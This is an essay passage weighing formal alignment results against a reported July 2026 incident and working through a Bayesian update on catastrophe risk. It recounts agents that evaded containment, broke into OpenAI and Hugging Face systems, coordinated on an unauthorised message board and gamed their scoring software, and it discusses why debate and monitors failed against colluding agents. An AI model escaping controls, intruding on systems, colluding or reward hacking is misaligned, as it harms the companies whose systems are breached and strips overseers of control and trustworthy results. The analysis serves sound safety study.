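The corrigibility result is arguably a better test than watermarking, because critics had said in advance that the problem was important. But it describes what an AI should want without explaining how to make one want it. A reader of Nayebi's account accepted that the formalism works and said the challenge was getting an actual AI to have such short-sighted safety objectives. If the formula doesn't make that any easier in a world headed for AI catastrophe, the risk estimate shouldn't fall much yet.

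### The July 2026 incident

The break-ins of summer 2026 are a different sort of evidence because they involved actual AI systems. In July, OpenAI was testing several models' cybersecurity skills with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

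Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. In his summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the board and that they were trying to trick the software that scored their work.

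This was reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Nayebi had described reward hacking as inevitable, but his theorem didn't predict this incident, because his argument is that finite testing misses rare states, and this behaviour wasn't especially rare. It had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, as CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports. OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

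A watermark, one of the four formal tools, could have shown that a model wrote the agents' messages, but there was little doubt about that on a board full of agents. If the attack left enough text on Hugging Face's systems, a watermark might have helped the company identify whose model was responsible, though it wouldn't have kept the agents out.

The backdoor theorems concern triggers that someone has planted, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone planted one. A hidden off-switch would have been useful only after people noticed what the agents were doing. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so noticing was probably harder than stopping them.

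Debate comes closer, because the agents were exploiting a weak judge. In principle, a second AI could have earned a reward for pointing out that a result was a cheat, and a person could have checked the evidence. But the published protocols are for judging answers to questions, while the agents took a long series of actions on a computer network. The agents also cooperated with one another, and debate depends above all on its players not doing so.

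The Alignment Research Center's method would be the most relevant if it worked on trained models, because it could then estimate how often a model would try to escape. It currently works on simple random networks. It is also designed for failures too rare to show up in tests, whereas OpenAI's models were already visibly misbehaving.

OpenAI chose more ordinary remedies. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists tighter network access, better confinement of running programs, closer monitoring of the models' reasoning, changes to training and a more centralised response to incidents. The company also says that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the missing factor in the causal calculation was use, because OpenAI already had a way to detect the problem but wasn't applying it to the tests.

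### How much the incident should move the estimate

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people will get. Her surprise is a reason to update a risk estimate, but the direction of the update is less obvious than it seems.

The 10% estimate might consist of a 5% chance of a catastrophe that comes without warning and a 5% chance of one that follows warnings people ignore. Suppose an incident like July's had a 10% chance of happening by now in the first case, an 80% chance in the second and a 30% chance if no catastrophe is coming. The estimate then rises from 10% to about 14%, and the share of that risk that comes from ignored warnings rises from half to almost 90%. The incident is therefore bad news about how AI systems behave, but it also makes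 it more likely that people will have a chance to respond.

Suppose instead that such an incident had a 60% chance in a safe world, perhaps because any company that trains models to hack will eventually have an accident. The estimate then falls to about 8%. The same incident can therefore make a reasonable person more or less worried, depending on this probability, which nobody has measured.

The investigators' evidence also has limits. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The behaviour had begun in May, so the independent account covers the attack better than the preceding weeks, when OpenAI might have prevented it. Because safeguards were reduced, the incident is also weaker evidence of how OpenAI's public products behave.

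Even so, the incident is probably stronger evidence than any of the solved problems. It involved capable models doing something their developers didn't want, so its relevance doesn't depend on whether a mathematical definition resembles a real AI. And nobody chose the question because it had a convenient answer.

People can easily choose the likelihoods after the event to support what they already believed. In September, Aaronson complained about people who keep saying they will take notice when AI does the next dramatic thing, and then find a reason why it doesn't count. He could hold himself to a standard that he and other sceptics had stated about twenty years earlier.

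Before starting on a problem, theorists could similarly write down how likely they are to solve it if alignment is manageable, and how likely if it isn't. Winer did part of this when he guessed the probability of each step in the Alignment Research Center's plan, but he didn't say how those guesses would change if AI were going to kill everyone.
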